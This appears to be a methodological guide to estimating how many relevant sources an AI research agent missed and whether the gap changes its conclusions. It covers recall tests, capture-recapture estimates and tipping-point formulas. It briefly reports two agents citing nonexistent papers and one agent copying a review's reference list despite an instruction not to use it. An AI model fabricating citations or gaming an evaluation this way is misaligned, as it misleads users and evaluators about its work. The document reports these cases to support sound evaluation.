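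| Declared politics | In the directory | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 12 | 6 |
| Conservative | 8 | 2 |
| Independent or Neutral | 20 | 2 |

Liberal papers are 30% of the county's press but 60% of the database. The agent's "press" is largely the Liberal press.

The historian next searches the ten papers for "Leicester" in late March 1885, when a large demonstration against compulsory vaccination took place there. The search finds reports in eight of them. Of the other two, one has no scans for 1885. The other has scans, but they were made from dark microfilm and their searchable text is gibberish.

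Then the historian reads random pages from the eight remaining papers until "vaccination" has appeared 50 times, 25 in cheap papers and 25 in more expensive ones. A search finds 21 of the 25 in the more expensive papers and 15 (60%) in the cheap ones. Even in a cheap paper, a search will nearly always find an editorial that uses the word five times, since the chance of missing all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, if the errors are independent. But it has a 40% chance of missing a two-line court report that uses the word once. The newspapers may therefore have reported the prosecutions even though the search did not find them.

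The historian has the agent read the court columns for twelve sample months as images, without using the search box. The agent finds 31 reports of prosecutions, compared with the 9 that the search had found.

The archivist at the county record office knows of unscanned microfilm there for 14 of the 30 missing newspapers, most of them Independent or Neutral. The office also has the handwritten minute books of the Boards of Guardians, the local bodies that enforced the vaccination law. The historian photographs the minute books and the same twelve months of the microfilm, has a model transcribe them, and checks 20 pages against the images. The minute books record 44 prosecutions in those months. Most of the 14 newspapers reported the cases without taking a side on compulsion, so the agency now attributes the opposition to the county's Liberal papers rather than to its press as a whole.

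## Estimating how many relevant sources were missed

A printed directory listed all 40 newspapers, so the historian in the vaccination example knew that 30 were missing. Few topics have such a directory, so one usually has to estimate how many documents an agent missed. The most reliable way is to check the agent's results against a list of relevant documents that someone else compiled. A weaker way is to run two searches and estimate from their overlap how many documents both missed. The weakest is to compare the agent's bibliography with the field as a whole.

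### Recall against a known set

Recall is the number of relevant documents found divided by the number that exist. Nobody knows how many exist for a whole field, so people measure recall against a known set, a list of relevant documents compiled independently of the agent. The studies in a published systematic review make a good known set, because the reviewers usually searched several databases, followed up references and judged each study against written criteria.

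Sampson, Zhang and colleagues (2006) used this approach in *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* to test search filters, which are ready-made combinations of search terms for finding one type of study. They pooled 2,014 trials from 105 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews in medicine. Of these trials, 1,456 were in MEDLINE, the database that makes up most of PubMed. The broadest filter retrieved 1,422 of them, a recall of 98%. Counting the 558 trials that MEDLINE lacked lowers recall to 71%. The lower figure is the relevant one for a research agent, because a document missing from the index is also missing from the report. A known set should therefore include documents outside the index that the agent searches.

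One review rarely includes enough studies to estimate recall. The reviews in the sample included a median of 12 trials, and Sampson and colleagues recommend using about 100 studies from several reviews. Pooling reviews also limits the effect of one poor search, but it can't correct an omission that all the reviews share. If every reviewer searched only in English, an agent that does the same could find the whole known set and still miss every Chinese study. Sampson and colleagues warn that recall measured this way can be high while actual recall is close to zero.

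Test collections built for AI agents are poor substitutes for a review, because they usually contain only documents that are easy to reach:

- Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built theirs entirely from open access PDFs, so it can't reveal a paywall gap. Even so, the best of six agents, GPT-5, reached an average recall of only 26% on broad questions when it searched the web. The target papers for each question were two related papers and the references they shared, so an agent could lose points for citing other papers that were just as relevant.
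- Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarGym*, gave models a fixed collection of 570,000 papers with records from arXiv. Gemini 3 Pro reached a recall of 95% and GPT-5.2 reached 84%, but GPT-5.2 managed only 40% on a set of harder questions. No paywall or blocked website stood in the way.

If a company advertises its agent's recall, it is worth asking whether the test included documents that the agent might be unable to open.

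### Keeping the list from the agent

An agent that finds the review can copy its reference list, and its recall then measures copying instead of searching. An instruction not to use the review may fail, as it did with NotebookLM in the "Spanish plume" test, so blocking the web addresses of the review and its dataset is safer. The prompt should not name the review, and after the run someone should search the log for the review's title and DOI.

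Blocking the review doesn't help if the model was trained on it. Al Kalbani and colleagues could not rule this out, because the plume review had appeared more than a year before their tests. Using an unpublished list, or a review published after the model's training ended, avoids the problem.

### Recall by year, publisher and language

A single recall figure can hide a large gap. Suppose a city's transport office asks an agent whether speed limits of 30 km/h reduce injuries to pedestrians. The office pools the studies from three recent reviews into a known set of 60 and compares it with the documents the agent found:

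| Group | In the known set | Found by the agent | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 60 | 43 | 72% |
| In English | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| In German | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Before 2005 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 2005 onwards | 45 | 37 | 82% |
| Elsevier journals | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Other journals | 25 | 20 | 80% |
| Government agencies and institutes | 15 | 6 | 40% |

The agent missed 17 documents, seven of which are agency reports in German. It may have missed these seven because of their language, or because the index holds little grey literature (reports and other documents issued outside journals and book publishers). Running a German query in a catalogue of agency reports would help distinguish between these explanations.

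Recall estimates from small groups are imprecise. If the known set is a fair sample of the literature, finding 43 of its 60 documents is compatible with a true recall of about 59% to 82%. For the German documents, finding 3 of 10 is compatible with a recall of 11% to 60%. The office can conclude that the agent probably has trouble with German documents, but not how much.

Recall is also worth computing separately for the search results, the documents opened and the documents cited. If 55 of the 60 relevant sources appeared in the search results and the report cites 30, better queries would find few additional sources.

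### Seven agents and a list of 19 papers

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, tested seven commercial agents against an expert's list of sources. The list came from a 2006 review led by Niederer, which covered how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps control heart muscle contraction. One table in the review drew on 19 research articles. The researchers ran each agent five times with the same prompt, asking for up to 20 articles on the subject published before 2005.

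The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, found an average of 54% of the 19 articles. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 39%, and Edison, an agent built for literature searches, found 29.5%. Results varied greatly between identical runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 1 and 7 of the articles and Opus between 7 and 14, so a single run could have made Opus look much worse or better than its average.

The expert list is an imperfect known set because it contains the sources for one table and may not include every relevant article. Opus cited about 20 papers per run, and only about half were on the list, but some of the others may have been just as relevant. Agents could cite at most 20 papers, so an agent could find the whole list only if it picked almost nothing else. Mistral's agent cited an average of 4.4 papers per run, so its average recall could not have exceeded 23%.

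Two of the seven agents cited papers that did not exist. These made up 27 of the 60 different papers cited by Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus and 20 of the 69 cited by GLM-5.2. Anyone measuring recall should first check that the cited documents exist, especially before using the length of a bibliography as a sign of coverage.

Of the real papers that the agents cited, 63% were free to read and 37% were closed. Romanov and colleagues suggest that limited access may have contributed to the low recall, but they did not test this by running the agents with a library login. The researchers themselves could obtain only 18 of the 19 articles. The articles' age may also have lowered recall. Many date from the 1980s and use terms that have since changed, so a query in current terms may not match them.

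### Estimating from the overlap of two searches

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and making a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. People also use this method, called capture-recapture, for literature searches.

Suppose N relevant documents exist. One search finds n₁ of them, another finds n₂, and m documents appear in both. If the searches are independent, the share of the second search's documents that the first also found, m/n₂, should be close to the first search's recall, n₁/N. Setting the two equal gives:

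N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The number that both searches missed is then (n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / m.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique*, applied this method to randomized trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched MEDLINE and separately searched the journal by hand, covering January 1984 to October 1994. They estimated a total of 160 trials (95% confidence interval 158 to 164) and concluded that the two searches together had missed about two. The method suited this case because the searches missed trials for different reasons. The hand searcher overlooked some articles, while MEDLINE had labelled others badly or held abstracts that did not describe the study's design.

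A known set can serve as one of the two searches. Suppose the agent in the speed limit example found 81 relevant documents, including the 43 in the known set. The estimated total is then 81 × 60 / 43 = 113. But both the agent and the reviewers had more trouble finding German documents, so the searches were not independent. Of the agent's 81 documents, 72 are in English and 9 in German. Separate estimates give 72 × 50 / 40 = 90 English documents and 9 × 10 / 3 = 30 German ones, or 120 in total. Splitting the documents into groups corrects for a weakness that both searches share, but only if both found some documents in each group.

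### How shared barriers distort the estimate

Webster and Kemp (2012) stress in *Estimating Omissions from Searches* that the formula assumes every document is equally likely to be found. Agents often violate this assumption because they meet the same barriers. Suppose two agents can both reach the same R of the N documents and no others. If the first finds a share p of the reachable documents and the second independently finds a share q, then they find n₁ = pR and n₂ = qR documents, with m = pqR found by both. The estimate n₁n₂/m is pR × qR / pqR = R, the number of reachable documents, however many others exist.

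The "Spanish plume" test shows how large the error can be. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found 57, so these two must have shared at least 42 + 40 − 57 = 25. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of at most 42 × 40 / 25 = 67 articles. Someone who relied on it would conclude that the two tools together found at least 85% of the articles, when they found at most 56%. Both tools ran on the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may have written similar queries.

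The estimate would have been better after the library login, when Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Those two runs must have shared between 59 and 79 articles, which puts the estimate between 82 and 110.

Dependence between searches can also make the estimate too high. If an English search and a Chinese search each find 40 documents and have only two in common, the formula gives a total of 800. The overlap is small because the searches cover different literatures, so it is weak evidence of how many documents exist.

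A small overlap makes the estimate very unreliable, even when the searches are independent. Suppose two searches find 20 and 15 documents, with 5 in common. The simple formula gives 30 missed documents, and Chapman's correction for small samples gives 25. Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's figure is often too low. Their own formula gives an average of 59 missed documents, with a standard deviation of 51, if every possible total is equally likely beforehand.

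With more than two searches, statisticians can model the dependence between them, but the estimate depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two estimates for a systematic review of treatments that keep bile duct stents open. A model the researchers selected by hand gave 82 missing articles, and an automated method gave 127.

Some researchers propose using the overlap estimate to decide when to stop searching. In *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) applied it to four medical databases and estimated that 49 articles existed on their topic, 42 of which they already knew. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) proposes a similar rule based on the bibliographies of literature reviews. If two AI agents do the searching, such a rule could stop them too early, because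 a large overlap may only mean that both have exhausted the same reachable documents.

Searches with different products aren't independent if the products draw on the same open databases. Tay says in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For* that Undermind, Elicit and Consensus do. It is better to pair an agent with a search that works differently, such as going through a journal's contents pages, following references or asking a specialist.

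Adding more tools doesn't remove the problem either. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions by people and by language models about which records to keep for a review. Of the 316 records that proved eligible, seven were kept in only one set, always one made by people. The study could not count eligible records that every workflow had rejected, because nobody checked those records further.

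### Comparing the bibliography with the field

Comparing the share of free articles in a report with the share in its field shows whether the report over-represents free articles. The same comparison works for publication year, publisher, language and citation count. It requires only the report and an index, but it doesn't estimate how many documents are missing.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* applied it on a large scale in an audit of ten language models. The models produced 69,557 references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and the audit confirmed 40,529 of them in Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar. The confirmed references were mostly open access (77% to 92%, depending on the model) and highly cited.

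The models had no search tool, so the audit measures which papers they can cite from their training. A research agent that searches may behave differently. The prompts also favoured famous papers by requesting either "the most important and influential papers" on a topic or the most significant recent advances. A human expert would also answer such requests with highly cited work.

The open access figure is also skewed because the audit counts only references that it could confirm. It confirmed 73% of the references in AI, where researchers usually post their papers online, but only 50% in structural engineering, where most work appears in subscription journals. That alone makes the confirmed references more open than the literature of the four fields. Models may also cite paywalled papers less accurately, so that more of those references failed the check. But failed checks can't fully explain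 the high open shares. If they did, models with more unconfirmed references should have had higher open shares. Instead, GPT-5-mini had the fewest unconfirmed references (11%) and the highest open share (92%), while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the most unconfirmed references (57%) and the lowest open share (77%).

The agents in the calcium-binding study could search, and only 63% of the papers they cited were open. A search returns records of paywalled articles, which an agent can cite even if it has read only an abstract. That probably explains part of the difference. But search alone does not remove the preference for free articles, since 91% of Edison's citations were open, compared with 72% for GLM-5.2 and 67% for Gemini. The topics also differ, and Romanov and colleagues do not report what share of the older literature on calcium binding is free, so it is unclear whether 63% is high or low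 for that literature.

An agent can cite a closed paper without reading it, as Wheeler's count of Gemini's sources suggests. A useful tally therefore counts full texts, abstracts and records without an abstract separately.

A bibliography can also look skewed when the AI tool received every relevant source. Codex favoured older articles and Claude Code newer ones even when both had received all 102 plume articles. A bibliography can also have exactly the same mix of sources as the field while including only 5% of them. The index used for comparison may have gaps too, so a report that cites few Chinese studies may look normal beside OpenAlex, which also has few of them.

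### When no known set exists

New topics often have no systematic review, so the best option is to build a small set of known relevant documents by hand. Two specialists can each list ten documents before they see the agent's report, including at least a few that are old, paywalled or in another language. Someone can also go through several years of the two or three main journals, as Spoor and colleagues did. Thirty documents won't give a precise recall figure, but if the agent missed 20 of them, its search needs more work.

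Another option is to check a random sample of what the search left out. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate language models, collected papers by searching for keywords in their titles. It then sampled from 132,899 other records that OpenAlex classed under language models or AI in healthcare. From the share of relevant papers in the sample, it estimated that the search had missed about 4,761 relevant papers in this pool. The search had found 7,138 in the same categories and years, so it had captured about 60% of the total. In the sample, the missed papers were more often about ChatGPT and less often about GPT-4 than the papers the search had found.

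Suppose an agent has found 90 relevant studies of phone bans in schools. OpenAlex lists 6,000 other records on phones, schools and pupils' behaviour from the same years. A second model reads the abstracts of 300 of them, chosen at random, and a person checks the ones it marks as relevant or doubtful. Six of the 300 are relevant, or 2%, so the agent probably missed about 2% of the 6,000, or 120 studies. With only six relevant records in the sample, the true number could be from about 55 to 260. That would mean the agent found between a quarter and three fifths of the relevant studies in this index.

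Sampling doesn't depend on a second search, so shared barriers such as paywalls don't distort it in the same way. But it can't count documents that are missing from the index or filed under an unrelated topic. Asking a few specialists and searching a national database can show whether there are many such documents.

If there is time for only one more search, it should use a different index and, ideally, a library login. When the same barriers probably limited both searches, the estimate of missed sources based on the overlap between searches is best reported as a minimum.

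## Testing whether the missing sources would change the conclusion

How much a coverage gap distorts a conclusion depends on how much weight the missing studies would have had and how far their findings differ from those the agent read. A short formula combines these two factors when a synthesis averages numbers. For other syntheses, the best test is to change the sources and see whether the conclusions change.

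### The error in a pooled result

A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies into one weighted average, called the pooled result. Studies often measure outcomes on different scales, so analysts convert the results to a common scale. One widely used scale is the standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

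Let p be the share of the total weight that belongs to the studies the agent reached, R the mean effect in those studies and M the mean effect in the studies it missed. The pooled result of the full literature, F, is then:

F = pR + (1 − p)M

The agent reports R, so its error is:

R − F = R − pR − (1 − p)M = (1 − p)(R − M)

Suppose the agent reached 60% of the evidence, with a mean effect of 0.5, and the missing studies have a mean of 0.1. The mean across all the evidence is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The error is the missing share times the difference between the two means, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the agent has overstated the effect by almost half.

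Usually nobody knows M, but one can calculate how extreme it would have to be to change the conclusion. This value is the tipping point. For a pooled result to fall to a threshold T, the missing studies need a mean of:

M = (T − pR) / (1 − p)

In the example, bringing the result to zero takes a mean of (0 − 0.3) / 0.4 = −0.75. The missing studies would have to find harm one and a half times as large as the benefit in the others, which is rarely plausible. A buyer may need more than a result above zero, however. If a treatment is worth its cost only when the effect is at least 0.2, a mean of −0.25 is enough to change the decision. The tipping point moves quickly with p, as these values for R = 0.5 show:

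| Share of the weight reached | Missing mean that lowers the result to 0 | Missing mean that lowers it to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −4.50 | −2.50 |
| 80% | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 60% | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| 40% | −0.33 | 0.00 |
| 20% | −0.13 | 0.13 |

An agent that has reached 90% of the evidence can ignore the rest unless the missing studies' results are very different from those it found. If it has reached only 40%, and the missing studies found no effect, an estimate of 0.5 would fall to 0.2.

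For odds ratios, the formula applies to their logarithms. If the reached studies have a pooled odds ratio of 0.8 and 60% of the weight, the missing studies would need a pooled odds ratio of 1.40 to bring the overall result to 1, which means no effect.

### Weights and how they shift

Recall counts documents, whereas p measures their weight, so the two can differ greatly. *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect* (Ewald, Klerings and colleagues, 2020) describes a meta-analysis of five trials in which two trials, both unpublished data from an industry sponsor, had 82.5% of the weight. None of the shortened searches tested could find those two. A search that finds only the other three has a recall of 60% but captures only 17.5% of the weight.

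More often, the missing studies are small. In the same research, the trials that a search of MEDLINE alone missed had a median of 100 participants, compared with 135 for those it found. In the simplest kind of meta-analysis, a study's weight is roughly proportional to its size, so someone who has only the abstracts of the missing studies can estimate p by adding up participants.

The fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same effect and gives each one a weight of 1/v, where v is the variance of its result. Adding studies doesn't change the weights of the others, so the formula is exact for this model. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between studies and uses a weight of 1/(v + τ²), where τ² is the variance of the true effects, estimated from the included studies. Adding studies that contradict the others raises τ² and shifts weight from large studies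 to small ones.

For example, an agent reaches a large study with an effect of 0.2 and a variance of 0.01, and a small one with an effect of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04. They agree closely enough that the estimate of τ² is zero, so the large study gets 80% of the weight and the weighted average, R, is 0.24. If the missing studies raise τ² to 0.16, the large study's share of the weight between the two falls to 54%, and R rises to 0.29 from this reweighting alone. When studies disagree this much, it is safer to add invented studies with the suspected mean and realistic sizes to the data and rerun the whole meta-analysis.

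Missing studies also make the estimate less precise. In a fixed-effect model, the standard error of the agent's result is 1/√p times that of the full result, so at p = 0.6 it is 29% larger. This happens even if the missing studies agree perfectly with the others, and it can make a statistically significant result inconclusive.

### Shortened searches in medicine

Ewald and colleagues measured how often an incomplete search changes a result. They took one meta-analysis from each of 47 Cochrane reviews and repeated the reviewers' searches in 14 shortened versions, which used one, two or three databases with or without the reference lists of the studies found. Depending on the version, the result was identical in 34% to 79% of the meta-analyses. In 6% to 13%, it reversed direction or could not be calculated because no data remained. None of the reversed results was statistically significant.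 The shortened searches did not consistently make effects look larger or smaller, and they increased standard errors by only 2% to 6% on average.

Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews*, simulated searching only PubMed for a much larger set of Cochrane reviews. According to Ewald and colleagues, 71% of the pooled odds ratios did not change and about 10% changed by more than 20%. The simulation optimistically assumed that a search finds every relevant study in PubMed.

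These figures are reassuring for a hurried human reviewer, but less so for a research agent. Even the least complete of the 14 versions missed only 14% of the trials in the median review, while agents in the recall tests often missed half or more. That puts the agents much further down the table of tipping points, where ordinary differences between studies can change a conclusion.

### Four ecological meta-analyses

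The missing studies are especially likely to differ from the included ones when they share a language. Konno, Akasaka and colleagues (2020), in *Ignoring non-English-language studies may bias ecological meta-analyses*, looked for ecological meta-analyses that used both English-language and Japanese-language studies. Among 40 articles with at least one author at a Japanese institution, 36 used only English-language studies and one used only Japanese-language studies. The other three contained four meta-analyses with at least ten effect sizes in each language. One study can supply several effect sizes, for example from different sites.

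| Subject | English effect sizes (studies) | Japanese effect sizes (studies) | Result from the English studies alone | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning rice fields and biodiversity | 11 (6) | 47 (25) | Biodiversity rises; in the Japanese studies and in all studies together, it falls | 0.03 |
| Light and the lifespan of leaves | 100 (13) | 34 (2) | Effect 23% stronger than in the Japanese studies and 7% stronger than in all studies | 0.02 |
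| Forest thinning and ground plants | 41 (6) | 24 (3) | Almost the same | 0.85 |
| Forest thinning and young trees | 26 (6) | 15 (4) | Effect 52% smaller than in the Japanese studies and 29% smaller than in all studies | 0.05 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two languages did not really differ. Konno and colleagues counted the first two as significant.)

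The formula shows why the rice-field result could reverse so easily. English studies supplied only 11 of the 58 effect sizes. If each effect size counts equally, a Japanese mean only 11/47, or 23%, as large as the English mean, and in the opposite direction, would cancel it. The formula also fits the young-tree result. English studies supplied 26 of the 41 effect sizes there, and the English effect was 52% smaller than the Japanese one. By the formula, the English effect should be 28% smaller than the combined effect, close to the reported 29%.

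All the rice-field studies took place in Japan, but researchers tended to publish on different organisms in each language. Japanese-language studies supplied 90% of the effect sizes for plants and all of those for amphibians and fish. After Konno and colleagues adjusted for the type of organism, effect sizes in the two languages no longer differed significantly. The English-language studies may have been sound, but their average covered a different mix of organisms.

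For leaves, the difference remained after similar adjustments, possibly because Japanese authors send their strongest results to English journals. The thinning studies on ground plants suggest the reverse. When Konno and colleagues used only the effect sizes with a reported standard deviation, the Japanese mean was about four times the English mean. Many of the Japanese studies treated measurements from the same site as independent, which may have inflated their results.

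Four meta-analyses from one pair of languages are too few to show how often this happens. The statistical tests treated every effect size as independent, although one study could supply up to 36 of them, so the p-values are probably too low. The selection was also limited to meta-analyses with at least ten Japanese effect sizes, where dropping Japanese studies can do the most harm.

### Other languages in medicine

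In medicine, dropping studies in languages other than English seldom changes much. In *Searching for non-English literature may be unnecessary for German HTA Reports*, Hausner, Sturtz and colleagues (2025) examined 70 health technology assessment (HTA) reports by their current or former employer, the German agency that assesses medical treatments. Of the 2,328 publications the reports drew on, 126 were not in English. Removing these changed the conclusions of four reports, on 13 outcomes. For 12 of these outcomes, no data remained. The other was pain after shoulder surgery. An English-language trial suggested that a device that moves the joint helped, but the results of a German-language trial conflicted with this, so removing the German-language trial made the device appear to help.

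In September 2018, the agency stopped searching for publications in most other languages but kept German. Seven of the ten publications that mattered were Chinese, so it could now miss similar ones. The analysis may also understate their influence, because it counted untranslated publications as irrelevant. However, all ten had a high risk of bias, so the reports may have lost little reliable evidence.

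Other medical research has found similar results. Hausner and colleagues cite a review by Dobrescu and colleagues in which leaving out studies in languages other than English changed the statistical significance of 23 of 259 meta-analyses (9%). The GRADE Working Group (2021), which develops methods for rating medical evidence, notes in its summary of that review that the effect seems larger in complementary and alternative medicine, where more of the studies are in other languages. Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues tested the same exclusion on 59 randomly selected Cochrane reviews in *Excluding non-English publications from evidence-syntheses did not change conclusions*.

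In *Grey literature in systematic reviews*, Hartling, Featherstone and colleagues (2017) studied 129 Cochrane reviews on children's health, 15 of which included studies in languages other than English. Removing those studies changed the estimated effect by about 10% or less in nine reviews, by 11% to 20% in two and by more than 20% in another two. The remaining two reviews, on Chinese herbs for influenza and on drugs that thin mucus, had no studies left. Eight reviews included unpublished studies, and one of these, on influenza drugs, would also have had no studies left without them.

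A missing group of studies can bias a result or remove it altogether. A missing result is easier to notice in a meta-analysis than in an agent's report, because the agent may leave the subject out or claim that no evidence exists.

### The direction of the language effect

An English-only search may miss mostly null results and so exaggerate benefits. *Assessment of Language and Indexing Biases Among Chinese-Sponsored Randomized Clinical Trials* reports that, among trials listed in China's national registry, those with positive results were 3.9 times as likely as those with negative results to appear in English, after adjustment for other differences.

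Other evidence points the opposite way. Physician's Weekly summarizes a comparison across 147 meta-analyses in which non-English trials showed larger effects than English ones. The ratio of their odds ratios was 0.86, so if English trials give an odds ratio of 0.80, non-English trials would typically give about 0.69. Leaving out the non-English trials makes a treatment look less effective.

Mheissen, Spineli and colleagues (2024), in *Language bias in orthodontic systematic reviews*, found the same tendency in 14 meta-analyses of treatments to straighten teeth. On average, the standardized mean difference was 0.29 more favourable to treatment in studies in languages other than English (reported as −0.29, 95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.05). They call the difference non-significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes differences large enough to matter. A fixed-effect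 model gave a difference of −0.31 with an interval that excluded zero (−0.58 to −0.05), but they consider this result misleading because the meta-analyses disagreed so much with one another. In four of the 14, the English studies had the larger effect.

Authors may save their best results for English journals at the same time as weaker study designs inflate the effects in some local journals. In a meta-analysis of physical therapy after stroke, *Publication language and the estimate of treatment effects of physical therapy* reports that studies in languages other than English had significantly worse methods but not significantly different results. An agent's user therefore can't assume the bias runs in one direction and apply a standard correction. Including the missing studies brings the result closer to that of the full literature, but may move it further from the truth if many of them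 are badly designed. The user can guard against this by assessing their quality, as one would for English studies.

### Why medicine and ecology differ

Much of the contrast comes from the share of evidence that is missing, 1 − p. Studies in languages other than English made up 4.4% of the studies in the children's health reviews and 3.8% in the orthodontic ones. At a weight of 4%, even a difference of 0.29 shifts the pooled result by only 0.01. In the rice-field meta-analysis, 81% of the effect sizes came from Japanese-language studies. Konno and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 36% of biodiversity conservation research is in languages other than English.

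The difference between the reached and missing studies, R − M, may also be larger in ecology. Medical trials test treatments on one species, and a drug that works in France will probably work in England. Ecologists combine results from many species and landscapes, and the real effects differ among them. Japanese academic societies have their own journals on particular groups of organisms, and international journals may reject a study of a local ecosystem as too specific. The language of a study is then related to the species or ecosystem it covers.

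Selective publication may widen the gap further. *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta-analyses in medicine, environmental sciences, psychology* estimates that correcting for this bias lowers the typical effect in environmental sciences from 0.62 to 0.43, and that medicine is the least affected of the fields it covers. The analysis did not compare languages, but the more heavily journals filter results, the more the studies they reject should differ from those they accept.

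The medical studies also cannot measure the effect of foreign-language studies that reviewers never found, because they only test the effect of removing the ones reviewers did find. Foreign-language studies may make up a small share of those reviews partly because the searches relied on international databases. The reassuring averages don't apply to a subject like traditional Chinese medicine, where nearly all the trials are in Chinese databases.

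### Open access and paywalled evidence

There is much less research on whether free articles reach different conclusions. Léonard and Tirelli (2023), in *Comparing Methodological Quality*, compared 167 open access studies of psychotherapy for depression with 190 paywalled ones. The open studies had larger samples and reported smaller effects. An agent that could read only the open studies would therefore report less benefit from psychotherapy than the full literature does, although larger studies may well be closer to the truth. The open studies were also more often rated at high risk of bias. Léonard and Tirelli suspect this is partly because open studies report their methods more fully, which gives a rater more to criticize. They classified articles as open if they were free on the publisher's website or PubMed, so an agent may be able to find free copies of some "paywalled" articles elsewhere.

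A meta-analysis of endurance training in low-oxygen air, *Aerobic Intermittent Hypoxic Training Is Not Beneficial for Maximal Oxygen Uptake*, found that open access studies reported larger gains in peak power than other studies (p = 0.005), but not significantly larger gains in oxygen uptake (p = 0.17). Open access was also associated with the decade and country of publication, so the difference in peak power may not be due to access.

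*Effects of Open Access* (2024), a literature review, found no difference in quality between open and closed publications. The two groups could still report different results, because they may cover different treatments, countries or periods. The available comparisons give no reason to expect a bias in a particular direction, but there are too few to rule one out. Anyone with a library login can check their own topic by calculating the mean effect separately for free and paywalled studies.

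### Conclusions without numbers

Many syntheses describe a debate or compare theories, so they have no pooled result to correct. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of sources affects such a text, using a review of how food systems become more sustainable. They collected 280 papers with the help of AI tools, and two researchers and the model Claude rated each for relevance. The researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant papers, and a second list of 31 came from Claude's ratings. Only six papers were on both lists, compared with the three or four that two random selections of 31 would share.

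Claude then wrote a review of each set from the same prompt. The reviews took different approaches, neither of which anyone had asked for. The review of Claude's own selection treated change in food systems as a technical matter and kept to the mainstream theory. The review of the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community, was critical and political, and discussed colonial history and economic power.

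The first review called for future research on power and on experience in the Global South, but the second showed that researchers had already explored these subjects at length. An agent's claim that something has not been studied is among the least reliable in its report, because a single missing paper can refute it.

The researchers' selection was also distorted. The review based on it criticized the mainstream theory without explaining it and left out 11 of the 31 papers. One of the researchers spent eight hours finding the missing papers and working them in. The search also missed a theory that Lahlou considered important. He had deliberately not mentioned it to his colleagues, to see whether the search would find it.

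The experiment covered one topic, and Lahlou and colleagues judged the reviews themselves, knowing which was which. They don't report writing each review several times, so some of the difference between the reviews could be chance. All 280 papers were available, so the test measured the effect of choosing sources rather than of being unable to reach them. But a review written from 31 papers depends on those papers whether the others were unavailable or just not chosen.

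Some claims without a pooled result still have a tipping point. Suppose a report says that most studies support a policy because 18 of the 25 it found do, and a recall test suggests that 25 more exist. The claim would be wrong if seven or fewer of the missing studies support the policy.

### What human reviewers leave out

Human reviewers also work from incomplete evidence. Neimann Rasmussen and Montgomery (2018), in *The prevalence of and factors associated with inclusion of non-English language studies*, cite an assessment of 300 Cochrane reviews, of which 27% explicitly excluded non-English studies and only 15% included any. They also examined all 123 reviews published by July 2016 by the Campbell Collaboration, which produces systematic reviews on social policy. Fifteen explicitly excluded non-English studies. Of the other 108, only 17 included any, for a total of 39 studies.

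Reviewers who set no language limit may still find almost no studies in other languages, because most search with English words. Only 11 of the Campbell teams used search terms in another language. Reviews by teams working in several countries included more foreign-language studies, and the obstacle reviewers named most often was a lack of money and time. Machine translation removes much of that obstacle for an AI agent.

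Human reviewers find much more of the rest of the literature than AI tools do. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* cites a 2025 evaluation by Lau and Golder in which AI tools limited to open access found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for traditional searches. If these shares also hold by statistical weight, the studies missing from a traditional search would need an average effect 17 times as large as that of the studies found, in the opposite direction, to cancel the result. For the AI tools, an opposite effect about two thirds as large as that of the studies found would be enough. An English-only restriction that does little harm in a thorough human review may therefore do more in an AI agent's report, which also misses many other studies.

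### A procedure for deciding when a gap matters

1. List the report's conclusions separately, and write beside each what would overturn it. This may be a threshold for a pooled result, a count for a claim about most studies, or a single document for a claim that no research exists.
2. Estimate the share of the evidence the agent reached, as a range. Start from recall against a known set and adjust for the size of the missing studies.
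3. Calculate the tipping point at both ends of the range.
4. Split the studies the agent did reach by language, access, year and country. If the groups disagree, use the mean of the group most like the missing studies as a first guess for M.
5. Obtain a random sample of the missing studies and compare its mean with the tipping point. If the two are far apart, further searching is unlikely to change the conclusion. If they are close, find the rest of the missing studies or weaken the conclusion.
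6. Check whether the missing studies concern different people, places or species. A correct average can hide a wrong conclusion about one of them.
7. For conclusions without numbers, give the agent the same prompt with the original sources and with a set that includes the missing ones. Run each version at least twice, and keep the conclusions that appear in all of them.

Suppose a health insurer wants to know whether group exercise classes reduce chronic back pain, and will pay for them if the effect is at least 0.15. Its AI agent pools 20 trials and reports an effect of 0.35. The agent also reports that the classes work as well for people over 70 as for younger people.

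A recall test suggests that the agent reached between 50% and 80% of the evidence by weight. If it reached 80%, the missing trials would need a mean effect of −0.65 to bring the result below 0.15. If it reached 50%, they would need a mean effect of only −0.05.

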